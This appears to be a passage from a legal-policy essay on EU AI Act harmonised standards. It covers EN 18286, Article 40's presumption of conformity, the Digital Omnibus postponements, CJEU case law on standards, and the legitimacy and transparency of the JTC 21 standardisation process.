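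### What the citation of EN 18286 gives a provider

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and gives companies a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17. That is fair as practical advice, but it is doubtful that the standard creates a legal presumption of conformity.

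Under Article 40(1), the presumption of conformity covers high-risk systems' compliance with the requirements in Section 2. Article 17 is in Section 3 and concerns the company. The 2025 request reflects this difference. In its preamble, the Commission ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 and separately asks for standards that also cover Article 17. On the wording of Article 40(1), an authority does not have to presume that a company complies with Article 17 because it follows EN 18286, though following the standard is good evidence of compliance.

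The July 2026 amendment complicates this reading. It adds a paragraph to Article 40(2) directing the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. The new paragraph refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3. The legislators evidently assumed that meeting a standard could create a presumption of conformity with Section 3 duties such as those in Article 17. But they did not change Article 40(1), which creates the presumption.

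A court might give weight to that assumption, particularly since it would be odd for the Commission to cite a standard that had no legal effect. The literal reading still seems stronger, because the new paragraph instructs the Commission to make a request and does not itself confer a benefit on anyone. The Commission's decision to cite the standard cannot confer one either, because an implementing decision cannot widen the Act. Until a court rules or the legislators amend Article 40(1), a cautious provider should treat EN 18286 as evidence.

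Even a full presumption for Article 17 would change little in the two cases. The CV company could show that it has a sound procedure for checking its data, but not that the data is good enough. The face recognition company would still need a notified body, because its freedom to choose depends on standards for the Section 2 requirements.

### Later duties, and the claim that standards are faster

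The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council give late standards as one reason, alongside delays in common specifications, guidance and national authorities. Providers could in principle have complied without standards, but the legislators judged that this would raise costs too much. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to standards will not automatically postpone them.

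For some systems, the postponement amounts to an exemption. A system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design can stay on sale without ever undergoing the assessment, and one early sale also exempts later copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

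The amendment also tries to prevent a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the Annex I product laws, such as those for medical devices, may assess the AI in these products if their earlier approval covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, so the deadline is 27 January 2028.

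Under the preamble, the power itself lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the duties on Annex I products begin. The operative text makes more sense because it sets a deadline only for the application. Under either reading, the rule does not help the face recognition company, which needs a body designated for biometrics under the AI Act itself.

The AI Act provides evidence against Kamara's 2017 claim that standards "in principle" develop faster than legislation. The EU took a little over three years to turn the proposed Act into law, while JTC 21 has existed for five and a half years and has one cited standard. The Digital Omnibus took under eight months from proposal to adoption, whereas EN 18286 took almost a year to go from a circulated draft to citation. However, an urgent amendment is easier to pass than a new statute, and JTC 21 spent its early years working towards a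 law that was still changing.

Kamara's objection that privacy by design was still too unsettled to standardise explains the delay better, since the Commission called the AI work "technically complex and novel" when it extended the deadline. Her case for keeping technical detail out of statutes still holds, because Parliament was hardly better placed than the standards bodies to write a robustness test in 2024. But when the technical detail was late, legislators also postponed the protection.

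## Is it legitimate to delegate to standards bodies?

The case against delegation is that harmonised standards have legal effects, companies can hardly avoid them, and private bodies decide what they contain. AI standards also include choices about fundamental rights, which technical expertise cannot settle. If all of this is true, private bodies are making law without the elections and public debates that constrain a parliament. Each step of the argument has an answer, but the answers are more convincing for toy standards than for standards covering software that ranks job applicants.

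### Legal effects

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a contract dispute between two companies in Ireland over building material that contained too much sulphur and damaged a building's floors. The contract required the material to meet a national standard, which transposed a harmonised European one. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard, although a private body had written it, because such a standard "forms part of EU law" once the Official Journal has published its reference. Nobody can tell whether a product has the presumption of conformity without consulting the standard. The Court also stressed that the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the standard's development.

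The main reply comes from the same judgment, which held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to establish that the material met the contract. A harmonised standard can therefore be part of EU law without being a rule that every court must apply. This only narrows the objection, because the presumption operates mainly between a company and a public authority, and the ruling left that effect intact.

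*Stichting Rookpreventie* (2022) is weaker evidence. It concerned International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards that EU legislation made compulsory for measuring emissions from filter cigarettes. The Court held that such standards bind the public only if the Official Journal has published them. Kamara (2025) discusses the case in *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* when asking whether standards are really voluntary. But no general rule makes harmonised standards compulsory, and the Official Journal publishes only their references. The ruling matters more for its underlying principle that people must be able to read a rule before it binds them.

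### Doing without the standard

*Fra.bo* (2012) shows that a voluntary standard can block access to a market. DVGW, a private German association, certified copper pipe fittings against its own standards. It added a 3,000-hour test, then rejected Fra.bo's results because they came from a laboratory it had not accredited. DVGW argued that the EU rules on free movement of goods did not bind a private association. The Court disagreed because DVGW in practice decided which fittings could enter the German market. German law presumed that certified fittings complied, only DVGW could certify them, and the alternative route through experts was costly and had no formal procedure.

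Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, cite *Fra.bo* as showing that harmonised standards can become mandatory in practice. DVGW's standard was not harmonised, so the case supports their claim only by analogy, and the analogy depends on how poor the alternatives to following the standard are. Under the AI Act, the alternatives vary. Without harmonised standards, the CV-screening company can still assess itself, while the face recognition company must pay a notified body for an assessment. That is a burden, but the Act at least lays down a procedure.

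In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice reversed the General Court's decision, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Anyone who wants to challenge a presumption of conformity needs to read the standard behind it.

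The Court also called the standards at issue "manifestly" mandatory, though it accepted that compliance with standards is not generally compulsory. That description should not be read too broadly, because one of the four standards concerned nickel, for which the EU's chemicals regulation prescribes CEN's test methods. For most other hazards, a toy maker can still take the longer route through a notified body.

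So companies can still lawfully show compliance in other ways, and the reply is legally correct. It is weaker as an argument that the delegation is legitimate, because only the company chooses whether to follow the standard. A job applicant whom the software rejects has no say in that choice, but is affected by the result either way.

### Who decides the content

Private organisations write the standards, and mostly private organisations audit companies against them. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the EU institutions can only approve and supervise. Almost 33% of CEN's publications originate at the international standards body ISO, and 73% of CENELEC's originate at ISO's electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

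The reply is that the European Commission sets the terms of the request and checks the result, while national standardisation bodies hold the decisive votes. For AI, this supervision is substantive. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials are observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. The Commission's checklist for the final review requires reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

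But the European Commission also writes that it is "not empowered to interfere" in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. If several thresholds would satisfy an abstract requirement, the committee picks one. The national votes do not make this a public choice, because national standardisation bodies are often private associations themselves.

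EU law limits the powers that institutions may delegate to outside bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy under a scrap-iron scheme that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had left to private-law bodies in Brussels. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making policy, or let the delegate escape the controls that would apply to the institution itself. In 2014, the Court accepted fairly broad powers for the EU agency that regulates securities markets because legislation confined those powers and courts could review them.

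*Meroni* probably does not apply directly to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC wrote standards long before the Commission asked them to, and the Commission itself still publishes the reference, which is the step that produces the legal effect. In *Elliott*, the Court stressed the Commission's control, which supports this reading. But the judgment also weakens the reading a little, because the more firmly the Court treats standards as EU law, the harder it is to argue that no power has been delegated. The Court did not settle the point.

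In her dissertation, Kamara sees a risk of conferring public powers on standards bodies, especially where a standard becomes mandatory in practice. She argues that their power to decide depends on how the standard is developed, how EU law refers to it and what kind of law it supports. This seems better than a yes-or-no answer, and the *Meroni* criteria for delegation are a helpful measure even if they are not binding. The Commission can check a test for a baby's rattle against a clear safety objective, but it has no such objective for "sufficiently representative" training data, so setting a numerical threshold for that phrase is a policy decision.

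### Choices about fundamental rights

In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman concludes from the Commission's request that CEN and CENELEC must make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) examined whether relying on standards leaves a gap in the protection of fundamental rights, and whether civil society groups could help close it by joining standards committees.

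Gornet and Maxwell doubt that better participation would be enough. They argue that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a court's judgment. They still think standards can help spread good practice. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI standards should take rights into account. The AI Act aims to reduce risks to those rights, so a standard that left them out would miss part of its purpose. She accepts that the criticisms of the standardisation process need an answer.

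These positions are closer than they look. A standard for CV-screening software can require the company to compare how often the software shortlists men and women in a sample of a given size, and to report the difference. That is Ho-Dac's point, and a committee that considered rights outside its remit might omit the comparison. But Gornet and Maxwell are also right, because whether a particular difference is unlawful discrimination depends on the job and the employer's reasons. A standard that also sets a pass mark creates a problem, because companies and inspectors may then treat the committee's figure as the legal limit.

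The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's own requirements, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. That right offers limited protection, because few applicants know that software rejected them, let alone how it treated others.

### Kamara's criticisms, and what *Elliott* does to one of them

Kamara wrote in 2017 that standards may supplement legislation but cannot replace it. In her November 2025 lecture, she used the legal scholar Harm Schepel's term "juridification" for standards acquiring the functions of law, and objected that they do so without the safeguards of law. She named three gaps: courts do not review standards, standards bodies are not liable when a defective product followed a bad standard, and there are problems of "throughput legitimacy".

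The point about judicial review needs qualifying after *Elliott*, in which the Court accepted jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard. But interpreting a standard is different from reviewing it, since a court can explain what a robustness test requires without deciding whether the test is strict enough. *Elliott* did not establish that a court can annul a standard.

A standard can also be challenged indirectly, because the decision to publish its reference is the Commission's own act, and the EU courts can review the Commission's acts. Since *Elliott*, the Commission has moved these references from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series, which makes their legal character clearer. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) discusses the actions that member states can bring. Private individuals, however, face strict conditions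 for suing in the EU courts, and a job applicant would usually have to start in a national court and persuade it to refer the question. Kamara's criticism therefore still holds in a narrower form, because the courts do not review the committee's choices directly, and indirect review is slow and mostly open to governments and well-funded companies.

The liability of standards bodies matters more as an incentive to write good tests than as a remedy for victims, who can normally sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer that relies on a weak test may pay for the harm, while the body that wrote the test does not. But many experts on these committees might well stay away if they or their organisations risked a lawsuit over every product that used their work.

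Kamara concludes that legislators should be cautious. She writes that technical expertise and "good practices" are "far from neutral contributions", and she wants thorough checks on quality and proper representation of interests. This is sensible, but legislators also need a way to decide which choices not to delegate to standards committees.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Political scientists distinguish several grounds on which people might accept a rule. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part in making it, and output legitimacy on how good the results are. Throughput legitimacy, which Vivien Schmidt added later, depends on whether the procedure is fair, open and accountable. Standards bodies have traditionally relied on output legitimacy. That is a reasonable defence for toy standards, because if a test fails to catch loose parts, accidents will sooner or later reveal the failure. But a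 bad fairness test can stay in use for years without anyone noticing, so fairness standards have to rely more on input and throughput legitimacy.

The data on input are poor. JTC 21's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire on members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gives no response rate, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login.

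The questionnaire's weakness is its category of independents. Gornet and Maxwell note that experts may work on their own behalf, so a self-employed consultant whose clients are technology companies could honestly tick that box. The questionnaire therefore neither refutes nor confirms the complaint that a few large companies dominate the work.

Attendance figures add little on this point. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, including consumer groups, trade unions and small firms.

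Influence also depends on who holds which post, and civil society does better on this than critics tend to acknowledge. ETUC, the trade union confederation, has led the inclusiveness group since 2023. SBS, which represents small businesses, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help to pay for this, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC across all their standardisation work. The environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the AI drafts. None of these groups can vote on the finished standard, so they depend on persuading others during drafting.

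### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). Citing *Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*, it argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the process of writing them must be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and require balanced membership, much as it does for its own expert groups.

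The group had already asked the Commission about transparency. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the standards organisations' code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of every meeting. The code is odd evidence of openness, because it also tells participants not to reveal, outside the official minutes and without consent, who said what or whom the speaker works for.

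The European Commission told the Ombudsman that a draft standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and the committee would lose their knowledge.

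The argument about conflicts of interest is convincing but addresses only part of the complaint, because a committee can keep an engineer from a large AI company as a member and still publish the company's name. The argument about drafts may be legally correct, but it means that outsiders learn how a threshold was chosen only after the vote, when they can no longer influence it. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

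The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026, announcing the outcome two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. She still suggested several ways for the Commission to encourage more transparent procedures. The finding supports the Commission's position on supervision. The suggestions give the complainant some support on openness but no remedy, since they do not bind the Commission, let alone CEN and CENELEC.

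### What the pending remedies would change

After *Public.Resource.Org*, the Commission decided in September 2024 to grant access to requested standards, including some that belong to ISO and IEC. Both organisations sued to annul that decision (case T-631/24). They argue that no overriding public interest justifies disclosure, that the Commission should have consulted them first, and that it owed them fair compensation for their intellectual property. The General Court had not yet ruled when Kamara discussed the case in November 2025.

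A win for the Commission would answer the objection that people must pay to read part of the law. A win for ISO and IEC could revive that objection for the large share of European standards that originate with them. Neither result would change who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2025) favour keeping the copyright but letting people read harmonised standards for free. This compromise would satisfy most readers but might not allow a campaign group to republish the text.

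The October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012, now before Parliament and the Council, goes further. EUbusiness reports that it would write free access into legislation through dedicated repositories, so readers would no longer have to rely on individual requests. Its transparency and accountability requirements address throughput legitimacy and could give the Commission firmer means than the encouragement the Ombudsman recommended. Their effect depends largely on whether they cover experts' affiliations and the drafting stage.

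The proposal's stronger duties on participation address input. Kamara lists bolder options raised in the 2025 consultation, including votes for consumer groups, small firms and other societal organisations, and a minimum share of seats for particular interests. Giving these groups votes would change more than giving them further opportunities to speak, but it would fit poorly with the 2022 amendment, which reserves decisions on requested standards for national bodies.

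Common specifications would meet the objection to private authorship, because the European Commission would decide the content and answer for it in court. But they would not automatically be more open. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, recommends clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy when the Commission drafts them. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use them for AI.

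The measures that EUbusiness and The Brussels Times describe do not include direct judicial review of standards or liability for standards bodies, so Kamara's criticisms on those two points would remain. So would the objection about fundamental rights. More seats and published minutes would improve a committee's decision on how much unequal treatment a CV tool may show, but if that decision belongs to elected legislators, they would have to set the amount, or at least its limits, in the AI Act itself.
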